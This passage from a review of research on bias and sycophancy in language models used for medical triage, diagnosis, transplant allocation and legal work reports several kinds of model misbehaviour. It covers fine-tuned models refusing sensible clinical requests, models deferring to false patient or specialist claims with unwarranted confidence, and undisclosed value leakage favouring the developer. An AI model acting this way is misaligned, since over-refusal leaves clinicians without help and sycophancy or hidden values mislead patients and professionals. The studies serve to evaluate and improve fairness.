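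In Chen and colleagues' own check, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 of 20 sensible requests and Llama 3 8B with only 12, which casts some doubt on their conclusion that the models did not become too ready to refuse. The models explained their refusals, but a clinician with a valid request would still have to ask again. The study also doesn't show that preference training caused the original problem, because it included no base models. A model could instead have learned to carry out any writing task during supervised fine-tuning.

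Newer models resist false beliefs better. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a simulated patient pressed a wrong diagnosis on a model over three turns. Models switched to the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of cases overall, and in 32.1% when it closely resembled the right one. When the patient claimed to have a condition the researchers had invented, Gemma 3 27B switched in 50% of cases, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports a similar pattern for false claims about health records. Larger models resisted these claims much better than small ones, but even GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 occasionally accepted one.

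Models are more likely to accept a wrong hint when it comes from a professional. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 on 200 diagnostic cases about the teeth and jaws, each in three versions. The first version was neutral, the second added that the finding was thought to indicate a particular wrong diagnosis, and the third attributed that diagnosis to a specialist radiologist.

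Accuracy across all five models was 58.8% in the neutral version and 35.5% when the wrong diagnosis came from a specialist. Gemini had the best score in the neutral version, 65.0%, but fell to 32.5%, one of the largest drops. DeepSeek fell by only 15.5 points and had the best score in the specialist version, 44.0%. The odds that a model adopted the wrong diagnosis were 2.92 times as high when it was attributed to a specialist. ChatGPT switched to the specialist's wrong answer in about 52% of the cases it had diagnosed correctly in the neutral version.

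The neutral version makes this a much better test than one that only counts wrong answers, but Geduk and colleagues asked each question once, in Turkish, with the models' reasoning modes switched off. The specialist was also always wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether deference does more harm than good. A specialist's opinion is evidence, and if radiologists are usually right, a model that gets 59% of cases right alone should often defer to them. The models' stated confidence is harder to defend. It averaged 76.7% when accuracy was 35.5%, and it no longer differed between right and wrong answers, so a clinician could not have used it to spot the errors.

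Training a model to ignore such hints may make it less responsive to context altogether, according to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), which describes sycophancy as a faulty version of the ordinary use of context. The paper found that when a prompt contained both a user's belief and a contrary claim from an apparently reliable source, models' answers more often agreed with the source. A model trained to ignore patients' mistaken beliefs might also give less weight to their wishes, because both reach it through the prompt.

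### Taking the client's side in legal work

Sycophancy is harder to measure in law, partly because lawyers are supposed to take a side. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) argues that the danger is selective use of the relevant facts more than plain agreement. A sound test would present the same dispute from each side in turn and check whether the model's verdict favors whichever party is the user. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this design for general disputes. The researchers wrote two accounts from one set of facts and presented the user as each party in turn. Two large legal studies from 2026 lack this control.

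*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) had 26 models interview simulated clients, who gave one party's version of events, and then write a legal memo. The 461 cases came from Chinese and American court opinions, and a panel of language models scored the memos against the court's findings. In a dispute about performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 collected 95% of the facts and made no unsupported claims. But its memo followed the client's theory of unpaid wages without checking whether a contract or policy promised the bonus, and it scored zero on the legal issues.

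Zhang and colleagues call this legal sycophancy. It could equally be weak legal reasoning, since no client described the same case neutrally. Clients who challenged the model lowered its scores much less than deferential or reluctant clients did, which would be surprising if giving in to pressure were the main cause of error.

The second study, *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026), tested models' trust in documents by asking seven models multiple-choice questions about how one piece of EU legislation affects another. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5% correctly from memory, 97.5% with the real legal texts, and 14.0% with subtly falsified ones, although the prompt allowed it to disregard misleading material. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%. Molfetta and colleagues conclude that law is especially vulnerable, but on medical questions the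 same model fell from 89.7% to 18.8%, and only the two GPT-OSS models held up much better in medicine than in law. A lawyer given a forged regulation might also reach the wrong answer. The results show a risk in connecting a model to unreliable documents, but they do not measure agreement with the user.

### Rankings that nobody chose

A model can also mislead users by answering according to values built into it. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found in *Value Leakage* that answers to practical questions shifted with such values, including a preference for morally good outcomes or for the company that developed the model, often without disclosure to the user. They distinguish this from sycophancy because it can work against what the user wants.

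*Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Kohane, 2024) was an early attempt to measure such values in triage. Kohane asked models which patient a doctor should see first in each of 200 pairs of invented patients. He used his own choices as a clinician as the standard, since clinicians disagree and no universal standard exists. He measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each scored 0.17, and Gemini Advanced scored 0.23.

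He then tried to align the models by putting 100 example decisions in the prompt, which is much simpler than preference training. GPT-4o's agreement rose to 0.26, but Gemini's fell to 0.14 and Claude's to 0.05. His Alignment Compliance Index combines the change in agreement with the change in consistency:

$$\text{ACI} = (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}) + w\,(P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}})$$

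$C$ is the average agreement with the clinician, $P$ is the average agreement between repeated runs of the same model, and $w$ is a weight, which Kohane set to 1. The index was 0.42 for GPT-4o, −0.34 for Gemini and −0.37 for Claude.

Because the index adds agreement and consistency, a model that makes the same unwanted choice every time may still score highly. When Kohane told GPT-4o to rank patients by the healthy years of life that it could save, the model's agreement with him dropped from 0.17 to 0.09, but its runs became identical and the index reached 1.07, the highest value in the study. Agreement also depended on the clinician's standard. Claude matched him perfectly on 20 easier pairs, but its kappa was only 0.31 after he changed the standard to put patients with eye pain first, and giving it examples of the new rule did not improve the result.

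*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with groups of people from earlier studies instead of relying on one expert. In the first experiment, two patients needed the same kidney and differed in age, drinking or number of dependents. When only age or only drinking differed, the models generally followed the human majority and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. The models disagreed about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, preferred patients with fewer dependents, while most people preferred those with more.

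Larger differences appeared when the models had to weigh one characteristic against another. The second experiment used eight patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank once a month or five times a day, and were healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The 289 human respondents generally put age ahead of drinking, with exceptions, but many models put drinking first. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker, and both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of the patients' other characteristics.

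In a third set of cases, which earlier researchers had designed to divide opinion, the models gave more weight than people did to expected years of life and to the hours a patient would work after the transplant. People cared more about time on the waiting list. Counting working hours disadvantages disabled or retired patients, even if no developer intended that.

In the first experiment, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2% and 6.2% of each model's answers. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin instead of choosing a patient, people used it in nearly every scenario, but most models almost never did. Replacing the coin with "I need more information" or with a statement that both patients deserved the kidney made little difference for most models.

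One objection is that a single person might be as consistent as the model, since the experiment compares many people with one model answering many times. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would use one model repeatedly, so the distribution of that model's answers is what matters. That seems right for allocation. If a slight majority of people would give the kidney to the younger patient, a panel of different doctors would sometimes choose the older one, while a model that consistently favored the younger patient never would. Preference collapse, in which training nearly eliminates a minority view, may explain the model's consistency, but the study tested no base models.

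The researchers fine-tuned four open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each person. The best, Qwen 3 14B, improved from predicting 58.0% of choices to 76.7%, about the same as a simple decision tree trained on the same data (77.6%). With the coin flip included, its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 65.8%. The fine-tuned models now flipped coins, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had not.

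Matching the majority is a questionable goal. The respondents came mostly from Western, educated and relatively rich populations, and many ethicists would object to lowering a drinker's chance of getting a kidney as a penalty for drinking. The scenarios also left out tissue matching and the other medical facts that real transplant decisions depend on.

### When a patient states a preference

A patient's own wishes should settle some of these questions. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested how much those wishes change a model's recommendation. Four models were given two short cases, one about cancer and one about heart disease, with a statement of what the patient wanted, for example that they valued quality of life over living longer. The twelve statements covered six kinds of preference, and a control version stated none. Each model rated how aggressive its recommendation was,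 from 1 to 5.

All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible change. (The paper's text also gives a range of 3% to 7%, which is inconsistent with its index.) When a preference clearly implied more or less aggressive treatment, DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved in the right direction, but Gemini 3 Pro's did so only 62.5% of the time.

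When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5 for treatment aggressiveness, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro each averaged 2.0. This 1.5-point gap is larger than the average effect of the patient's wishes in any of the four models. If the pattern holds more widely, a hospital's choice of AI supplier could affect treatment more than the patient's stated wishes do.

The evidence is thin, however, because Basu tested only two cases, once each, and the models may use the scale differently. No clinician judged how far the recommendations should have moved, and a small shift may be right when the medical facts leave little choice. Six changes to the prompt produced no statistically significant improvement in GPT-5.2. Making it list the patient's values before reasoning made it slightly less responsive to them.

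### Whether helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty conflict

Developers often describe the aims of alignment as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) argue that these aims conflict and that RLHF hides the conflict instead of resolving it. A perfectly helpful assistant would carry out harmful requests, but making it perfectly harmless would lead it to refuse innocent questions, such as how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer. Refusals can also do harm, for example when a model will not tell a story about a transgender person. Sycophancy makes an answer less honest while making it look helpful and harmless.

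Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues add that developers have often left "helpful" and "harmless" undefined. In one influential project, Anthropic let its labellers interpret them as they saw fit. Labellers may also choose what they expect a Western employer to want, and no group of them can speak for everyone. The researchers conclude that technical methods cannot settle whose values a model should follow, and that the decision must involve laws, institutions and the people affected.

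Their argument shows that a single preference score resolves conflicts between aims poorly, but not that such conflicts can't be resolved. Doctors and lawyers face similar conflicts and have professional rules about which duty comes first. A developer could likewise write explicit rules, have experts label the answers, or rank the aims, for example by putting honesty before the user's satisfaction.

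*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) defends rules written as prohibitions. It argues that asking labellers which answer is better encourages them to reward agreement, and that no amount of preference data can remove the problem. The claim about preference data is too strong. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, the reward models favored correcting the user on most prompts, and their theory implies that training on labels that consistently favor correction would produce a reward model that also favors it. Shapira and colleagues nevertheless see their results as support for feedback based on explicit rules or on oversight by other models.

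### A letter refusing treatment

A doctor might ask a hospital's model to write a letter refusing a patient a place at a pain clinic on the grounds that women from the patient's ethnic group exaggerate pain. None of these studies tested such a request, but their findings help show what could happen. A labeller might compare three replies: a fluent version of the letter, a flat refusal to write it, and a reply that identifies the stereotype, asks what the examination found and offers to write a letter based on the results.

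If being helpful means doing what the doctor asked, the fluent letter is the most helpful reply. The letter harms the patient, who takes no part in the conversation and never rates the answer, so a labeller who thinks only of the doctor may judge it harmless. The third reply is honest, and arguably also helpful and harmless, since the doctor's real task is to treat the patient properly. Much of the conflict between these aims in this case therefore comes from a narrow idea of helpfulness. A labeller without medical training might still assume that the doctor knows best and choose the letter.

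Each of the proposed solutions can deal with this version. A rule against refusing care because of ethnicity excludes the letter without weighing aims. So does ranking accuracy and the patient's safety above the doctor's instructions. An expert labeller would probably reject the letter too, unless the expert shared the stereotype, and then the label would reinforce it.

The request is harder to catch if the doctor leaves out the stereotype and asks for a letter about "a pattern of exaggerated complaints". With no forbidden ground in the request, the model would have to ask what evidence supports the claim. In Zhang and colleagues' legal interviews, models often failed to ask the necessary questions. A model might also add plausible clinical reasons of its own, and persuasive wording can mislead the clinician who has to sign. An expert who saw only the letter might approve it. A rule for such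 cases would have to require evidence for every reason given.

Rules can also prohibit too much. A ban on mentioning sex in any refusal of treatment would block an accurate letter explaining that a drug is dangerous in pregnancy. Training a model to refuse bad requests can also make it fail to carry out some good ones. Chen and colleagues' two fine-tuned models failed to carry out 5 and 8 of 20 sensible requests.

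Prohibitions help least when a clinic has one place left and two patients in equal pain, because a rule against stereotypes doesn't determine whether a long wait should count for more than dependent children. Labels from one expert would give the model that expert's ranking, as Kohane's examples were meant to do. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue more convincingly that someone responsible for the clinic has to choose the order of priority openly, so that patients can challenge it. The hospital would then have to check that the model's recommendations follow that order, because the models in Basu's test mentioned the patient's values every time, even when their advice changed little.

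## Evidence from healthcare

Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic (AIM Research, *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI*). Each case had 32 versions that differed only in the patient's background, such as race, income, housing or gender identity. The study, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, produced more than 1.7 million recommendations on triage, tests, treatment and mental health evaluation, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025).

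The models sometimes changed their advice when only the patient's background changed. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and no further testing more often for low-income patients. Some models also recommended mental health evaluations for certain LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as the clinical facts warranted, according to Tzortzatou Nanopoulou's *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026). A sevenfold increase could be a rise from 1% to 7% or from 10% to 70%, and the second would matter far more to a hospital.

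In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases, running each case once with each of 32 demographic labels and once with no label. The model's decisions varied with the labels at least as much as GPT-4o's, and apparently more on several measures.

### Urgency

The young woman whom Claude rarely sent to the emergency room, and the young man whom it nearly always sent, were two of seven patients in Wong's triage experiment. Three models assessed each patient 30 times, which makes 630 trials. Wong's explanation for the gap is that the models first settle on a diagnosis, usually idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH) for young women, and then choose the urgency to match. The results for Gemini 3.5 Flash allow a check on this explanation:

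| Patient | Diagnosis of IIH | Tumour or other mass mentioned | Sent to emergency room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 25 | 100% | 87% | 0% |
| Man, 25 | 77% | 97% | 23% |
| Woman, 38 | 100% | 87% | 0% |
| Man, 38 | 27% | 100% | 33% |
| Sex not stated, 38 | 93% | 93% | 17% |
| Woman, 65 | 0% | 73% | 90% |
| Man, 65 | 0% | 97% | 90% |

The explanation accounts for only some of the results. Gemini mentioned a possible tumour for most of the young women but sent none of them to the emergency room. It rarely diagnosed IIH in men of 38, yet it sent only a third of them. Claude diagnosed IIH in 86.7% of runs for the woman of 38 and sent her to the emergency room every time. GPT-5.4-mini mentioned a mass less often for the man of 38 (16.7%) than for the man of 25 (33.3%), but sent the older man more often (93.3% against 66.7%). Age therefore seems to affect urgency through something other than the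 diagnosis, so stopping the models from jumping to IIH might not close the whole gap. A more direct test would give the same diagnosis in every prompt and change only the patient's sex.

### When disease frequency justifies a difference

IIH really is much more common in women, especially those of childbearing age, so it is fair to ask whether the models were right to treat young women's symptoms as less urgent. Ordinary decision analysis gives a way to answer. A patient should go to the emergency room if

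$$\sum_d P(d \mid s, g)\, b_d > c$$

where $d$ is a possible cause, $P(d \mid s, g)$ is its probability given the symptoms $s$ and the patient's sex $g$, $b_d$ is how much a patient with that cause gains from going to the emergency room instead of booking an appointment, and $c$ is the cost of the visit to the patient and the hospital. Sex affects the sum only through the probabilities.

In an example with invented numbers, half of the young men with these symptoms have a tumour and half have IIH. Tumours are equally common in young women, but IIH is seven times as common in women, so one woman in eight with the symptoms has a tumour and the rest have IIH. Let $c$ be 1, the benefit for a patient with a tumour be 5, and the benefit for a patient with IIH be $b$. The sum is then $2.5 + 0.5b$ for men and $0.625 + 0.875b$ for women, so men should always go and women should go whenever $b$ is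 above 0.43. Even a sevenfold difference in frequency therefore justifies different advice only if the emergency room does little for patients with IIH.

The dispute is then about $b$, which is a medical question. Wong considers it high because of the danger to the patient's sight. "Doctor appointment" does not guarantee a date, so it may not give the same protection, even if an appointment within a day or two would. In the invented example, a rule that sends every woman to a doctor appointment also delays the diagnosis of as many tumours as the same rule would for men.

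Disease frequency can't explain all of the answers, whatever the value of $b$. Claude recommended the emergency room to the 25-year-old woman in 6.7% of runs and to the 38-year-old woman in every run, although both are of childbearing age and it mostly gave them the same diagnosis. A doctor reasoning from the frequency of IIH would have no obvious reason to treat them so differently.

Such reasoning also depends on accurate frequencies. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, asked three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, to write typical patient cases for teaching. Men made up 79.2% of Ernie's patients with hypertension, compared with 42.4% in national data, and Baichuan's cases included no patients from ethnic minorities. These results are a reason not to rely on a model's picture of the typical patient when deciding who can wait,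 although invented teaching cases are not estimates of how common a disease is.

A patient's sex often stands in for information a nurse could get by asking. Wong suggests that body weight and medication history would help the models with these symptoms, but the test gave them no way to obtain this information. In other cases, sex itself affects the medical risk, and further questions would not remove the difference. For example, a pregnant woman with a severe headache and blurred vision may have pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, so a model would be wrong to rate her case no more urgent than that of a man with the same symptoms.

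### Stigmatizing details in emergency records

Paired tests on invented patients can't show which answer was right. Philip Jarrett and colleagues got closer by using what later happened to real patients. Their 2026 paper in *npj Digital Medicine* is described in UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026). Using records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, they paired patients who had seemed equally ill on arrival but only one of whom later deteriorated. Three open models had to choose which patient to see first. With only neutral clinical information, all three did well above chance at picking the patient who would deteriorate.

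The researchers then added one of 18 kinds of detail to the records. In *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, Alexander (2026) reports the results of 221,556 comparisons. A note that the patient often visited the emergency department worsened choices in every model and dataset, turning the model away from the patient who later deteriorated in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. The effects varied a lot between models.

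Harsher descriptions lowered patients' priority by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more than neutral ones did. The researchers present this as an effect of wording, but some of their pairs also describe different facts. One compares "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". The second patient is in more danger from overdose and infection, so the models had a medical reason to raise that patient's priority, which makes lowering it harder to defend.

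The case against using a record of frequent visits is less complete. Adding such a record to the cases of patients known to have deteriorated shows how it harms them, but not whether frequent visitors in general deteriorate less often than other patients who look equally ill. If they do, a model that lowers their priority is right on average but wrong about the patients who deteriorated. Comparing patients who actually had many previous visits with patients who didn't would help settle this.

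Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift in these three models, which is reassuring about direct racial bias. But clinicians use stigmatizing wording more often about Black and homeless patients, so a model that reacts to the wording can still treat those groups worse. Other triage tests did find direct effects of race, though not always against the expected group. Liu, Zheng and colleagues found no consistent direction in most of their diagnostic comparisons. In the "Disparity Laundering" experiment, described in SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026), teams of models tended to rate Black patients as more urgent.

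### Diagnosis

In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,152 short cases and gave them to ten models, two from each of five families. Each case opened with the patient's sex, race, age, income, command of English and place of residence. The clinical text that followed was identical within each matched pair. Half of the cases clearly met the official criteria for anorexia nervosa, and the other half used vaguer language that left room for other diagnoses.

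In the clear cases, the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous cases they did so 23.6% of the time on average, and the patient's background made a large difference. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 would mean no difference:

| Comparison, ambiguous cases | Diagnosis | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White patients | Major depression | 6.09 | 5.13 to 7.24 |
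| Latino and White patients | Major depression | 9.57 | 8.00 to 11.45 |
| Asian and White patients | Anorexia | 2.88 | 2.44 to 3.42 |
| Women and men | Anorexia | 0.43 | 0.37 to 0.49 |

McCalla and colleagues describe the first result as Black patients being over six times more likely to be diagnosed with depression, but this figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the difference in likelihood when a diagnosis is common. If the models diagnosed depression in half of the White patients, an odds ratio of 6.09 would mean they diagnosed it in 86% of Black patients with identical symptoms. That is 1.7 times the rate for White patients, which is still a very large gap.

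It is unclear which patients got the worse answer, because the ambiguous cases have no correct diagnosis. One of them describes a stressful event, reduced appetite, social withdrawal and flat emotion, which fits depression at least as well as anorexia. If depression was the better answer, the models did worse with the White patients. The experiment does show that a patient's race can determine a model's diagnosis when the symptoms don't, and many real patients have similarly ambiguous symptoms. A hospital that tested a model only on textbook cases would miss this bias.

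In the Chinese study, Liu, Zheng and colleagues used a firmer standard, experts' rankings of the likely diagnoses for 19 teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They wrote 32 versions of each case, varying the patient's sex, ethnicity (Han or minority), education, income and health insurance, and collected 45,600 answers from the three models. In 11 of the 19 cases, changing at least one characteristic significantly changed how high the models ranked the experts' first choice. Sex had an effect in eight cases, ethnicity in seven, income in five, education in three and insurance in two.

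Except for insurance, where insured patients did better in both cases, a group could do better in one case and worse in another. A general prejudice against women, for example, is therefore an unlikely explanation. Individual patients could still be harmed when their diagnosis drops down the list, and an audit that averaged over all 19 cases could miss this. The effects may also be small, since each comparison had about 1,200 answers on each side, and with that many, even a slight change in rank can be statistically significant.

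### Tests and treatment

Omar and colleagues' finding on scans is the hardest of their results to justify. A CT scan reveals as much about a poor patient as about a rich one, and poorer people tend to have more illness, so disease frequency would be a reason to scan them more often. Whether to decline a scan they can't afford is the patient's decision, which they can only make after hearing that the scan is advisable.

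Mental health referrals are more debatable. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, tested ten models on 100 simulated patients with bowel complaints. Each case had 34 versions, including one with no background information, and the models answered four questions about each version, giving 136,000 answers. Answers differed between versions most often on whether to refer the patient for a mental health assessment. Compared with the version without background, the odds of a referral were 1.63 times as high for homeless Black patients, 1.50 times for Black transgender women, 1.49 times for patients with low incomes and 1.48 times for the unemployed. If the models referred 20% of patients without a stated background, an odds ratio of 1.5 would mean they referred about 27% of patients in the other group.

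Homelessness and unemployment often go with poor mental health, so some of these patients might welcome a mental health referral. The referral could do harm, though, if a doctor attributes a physical disease to the patient's state of mind and refers the patient instead of ordering an endoscopy. Levartovsky and colleagues asked the four questions separately, so the models never had to choose one option over another. Two senior gastroenterologists checked the cases, but the study compared the models' answers with their answers to each case's neutral version, not with a doctor's recommendations, so the right referral rate is unknown. ChatGPT o1 wrote all of the cases and may have introduced some bias of its own.

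The Chinese models more often referred minority, uninsured and poor patients to another hospital. Liu, Zheng and colleagues regard this as a possible refusal to treat, but a referral might equally get a patient to a better hospital, and the two can't be distinguished from the referral rate. In a separate set of eight cases, the same models were more likely to recommend pain medication for men than for women. This difference has no such benign explanation, and human doctors are often criticized for it too.

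A 2025 study gave ten hypothetical psychiatric cases to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and NewMes-1, with the patient's race stated, implied or left open. According to MD Psych Foundation's *Schizophrenia Diagnoses By Large Language Models Show Highest Likelihood Of Racial Bias*, a clinical neuropsychologist and a social psychologist rated the answers on a scale from 0 to 3. Lutton (2025) reports in *Schizophrenia Diagnoses Have Highest Likelihood of AI Racial Bias, Study Shows* that the models were more likely to suggest inferior treatment when the case stated or implied that the patient was Black, and that the bias was greatest for schizophrenia. Ten cases and two raters are limited evidence for ranking illnesses by bias. The effect of implied race suggests that leaving race out of the record would not be enough to prevent bias.

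### How the models compare with clinicians

A model that treats groups unequally may still be fairer than the people it assists, but few studies test both on the same cases. Most refer to earlier research on doctors instead. Wong, for example, cites evidence that doctors more often attribute women's pain to psychological causes and that women with acute heart disease get slower and less intensive care. The similarity to the model's bias is suggestive, but this evidence doesn't show whether a doctor would have sent the young woman with blurred vision home.

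The eating disorder results match human biases less closely. Clinicians tend to picture a person with anorexia as a thin, affluent White girl and to overlook the illness in men and ethnic minorities. The models diagnosed anorexia more often in men than in women, and more often in Asian patients than in White ones. The depression results also differed from the human pattern, in which doctors often miss mood disorders in Black patients and diagnose schizophrenia instead. Several of these results are the opposite of what we would expect if models simply copied doctors' prejudices.

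A 2026 study in *Nature Health* compared models with people, though not on medical decisions. According to Geekweek Interia's *ChatGPT i Claude dyskryminują chorych. Naukowcy odkryli przyczynę*, models including ChatGPT and Claude were 13 to 17 times more likely to give a fictional story a bad ending when the main character had a condition such as schizophrenia, depression or AIDS than when the character was healthy. The article also reports that the models' choices were less prejudiced than those of the human participants, although one of its headings states the opposite for mental illness. Illness often leads to misfortune in both stories and life, so an unhappy ending is weak evidence of contempt for sick people and even weaker evidence of how a model would treat them in a clinic.

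*Evaluating the Potential Impact of AI on Urinary Tract Infection Diagnosis* (Iscoe, Li et al., 2026) offers a better template because it compares an AI model with a stand-in for emergency physicians' diagnoses. The model had lower rates of both overdiagnosis and underdiagnosis in every combination of demographic groups. Neither was clearly more consistent across groups. The model's accuracy varied less between groups than the physicians' did, but another measure of its performance varied more, and the confidence intervals overlapped widely. The model produces a probability that doctors compare with a threshold, so it may be more like an older risk score than a chatbot. The same design would work for a chatbot, and a hospital could use it to find out whether a biased model would still improve on its current practice.

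### Whether alignment caused the differences

None of these clinical studies compared a base model with its aligned version, so every account of where the differences came from is an inference. Some inferences are better than others:

| Result | How pre-training text could cause it | How alignment could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Young women sent to the emergency room less often | Medical writing links IIH with young women | Labellers may prefer one confident diagnosis to a cautious list |
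| Lower priority for frequent visitors and psychiatric patients | Clinical and everyday writing contains the same stigma | No obvious way, unless labellers share the stigma |
| Fewer scans for poor patients | Texts describe who usually gets scans | Labellers may like advice that spares the patient expense |
| More mental health referrals for transgender and homeless patients | Texts link these groups with mental illness | Labellers may reward concern for vulnerable people |
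| Fewer anorexia diagnoses for women | No obvious way, since the common stereotype is the reverse | Training against stereotypes may overcorrect |

Pre-training is the more likely source of Wong's result. The gap matches what medical texts report about IIH, including its disappearance at 65, and labellers comparing chatbot answers seem unlikely to have taught three companies' models the same fact about age. The reaction to stigmatizing details probably has a similar origin. Rebecca Payne, a physician at Bangor University, takes this view of the *Nature Health* results. "AI is regurgitating every human bias that we put into it," she told Safety News in *AI Chatbots play growing role from hiring to health care*. Her opinion is informed, but the experiment did not test it.

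The mental health referrals are the finding most likely to be an effect of alignment. Developers train chatbots to respond with care to people in difficulty, and a model that overdoes this might suggest counselling to a homeless man with a bowel complaint. The low rate of anorexia diagnoses in women may also be overcorrection, although it could equally be an artifact of the ambiguous cases. Liu, Zheng and colleagues warn that RLHF can pass on raters' prejudices, but their results neither support nor contradict this, because the shifts have no consistent direction that would indicate their source.

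Alignment can be partly responsible for a bias it did not create, because preference training may fail to remove a bias the model acquired in pre-training. The results for GPT-5 are consistent with this. It did not improve on GPT-4o, so several more months of alignment work did not remove the differences. But the two models also differ in their pre-training, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two stages.

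In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o and the Chinese model Qwen3 generally gave more stigmatizing answers about mental illness in Chinese than in English. On a scale measuring perceived stigma around depression, GPT-4o averaged 2.73 in Chinese and 2.21 in English, though on another scale the difference was tiny (4.44 and 4.39). The models' American and Chinese developers are unlikely to have used the same labellers, so the shared pattern suggests that the bias comes from the training texts in each language. Less safety training in Chinese at both companies could also explain it.

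With modest resources, researchers could largely determine whether alignment caused this effect. Jarrett and colleagues used open models, and developers often publish the base versions of such models. Both base and aligned versions can complete a prompt that describes two patients and ends with "The patient to see first is". If adding "17 visits in the past 12 months" shifts the probability of each patient being chosen equally in both versions, alignment did not cause the effect.

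### Simulated cases and documented harm

None of these experiments used a model's answers to decide a patient's care. Most of the patients were invented. Jarrett and colleagues studied real patients, some of whom deteriorated, but human staff had treated them before the models made their choices. The study therefore shows which patients a model would have put at risk.

Documented cases of biased software harming patients mostly concern older systems. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou discusses three well-known failures of AI in healthcare: a tool that predicted sepsis poorly, an oncology system that reportedly gave unsafe advice, and the health score based on the cost of care. Only the health score treated groups unfairly, and it was not a language model. McCalla and colleagues cite an analysis of reported incidents involving AI in health, in which bias and discrimination were among the most common harms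 and many incidents apparently went unreported. If a chatbot wrongly tells a woman to book an appointment, she cannot know that it would have told a man to go to hospital, so few complaints of this kind will be recorded.

Several things can prevent a biased answer from harming a patient. The young woman may go to the emergency room anyway, or a nurse may overrule the model, although clinicians also change their own answers after seeing a model's. A hospital's instructions to the model could also shrink or widen the gap that Wong measured. To document harm, a hospital would have to record what the model advised, what staff then did and how the patient fared, and compare groups of patients who were equally ill on arrival. Jarrett and colleagues' pairs show that hospital records contain enough information to find such patients.

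## Evidence from courts, policing and sentencing

In a criminal case, each official works largely from what the last one wrote. The priority code a call handler assigns affects how fast the police arrive, a witness statement shapes the charge, and a short summary of the case file may be most of what a sentencing judge reads. A language model that distorts one of these documents can therefore affect later decisions by people who never used it.

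### What police forces and courts use

Public information about how criminal justice agencies use AI is patchy. *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (2025) catalogues tools from facial recognition to language models, but it includes trials and experiments as well as tools in regular use. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hertfordshire Constabulary has tested ADA, a tool that drafts witness statements from interviews. West Midlands Police used Microsoft Copilot while gathering intelligence that led to a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans at a 2025 football match. The chief constable later told a parliamentary committee that Copilot had produced an incorrect result about another of the club's matches.

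*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists Copilot and TRULEO, an American police product, as tools already deployed for summarising incident reports. Staff of Axon, which sells body cameras to police forces, co-wrote a paper on drafting police reports from faulty speech transcripts (Ibrahim, Fu and colleagues, 2025, *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs*). Their involvement shows commercial interest but not how many forces use such a product. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*) report that American call centres already use AI to sort non-emergency calls, but they found AI classification of emergency calls only in research.

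Posner and Saran (2026) report in *Judge AI* that judges and arbitrators already use general-purpose models, but that no court has yet let one act as the judge. All the experiments below on verdicts and sentences are therefore simulations.

### The emergency call

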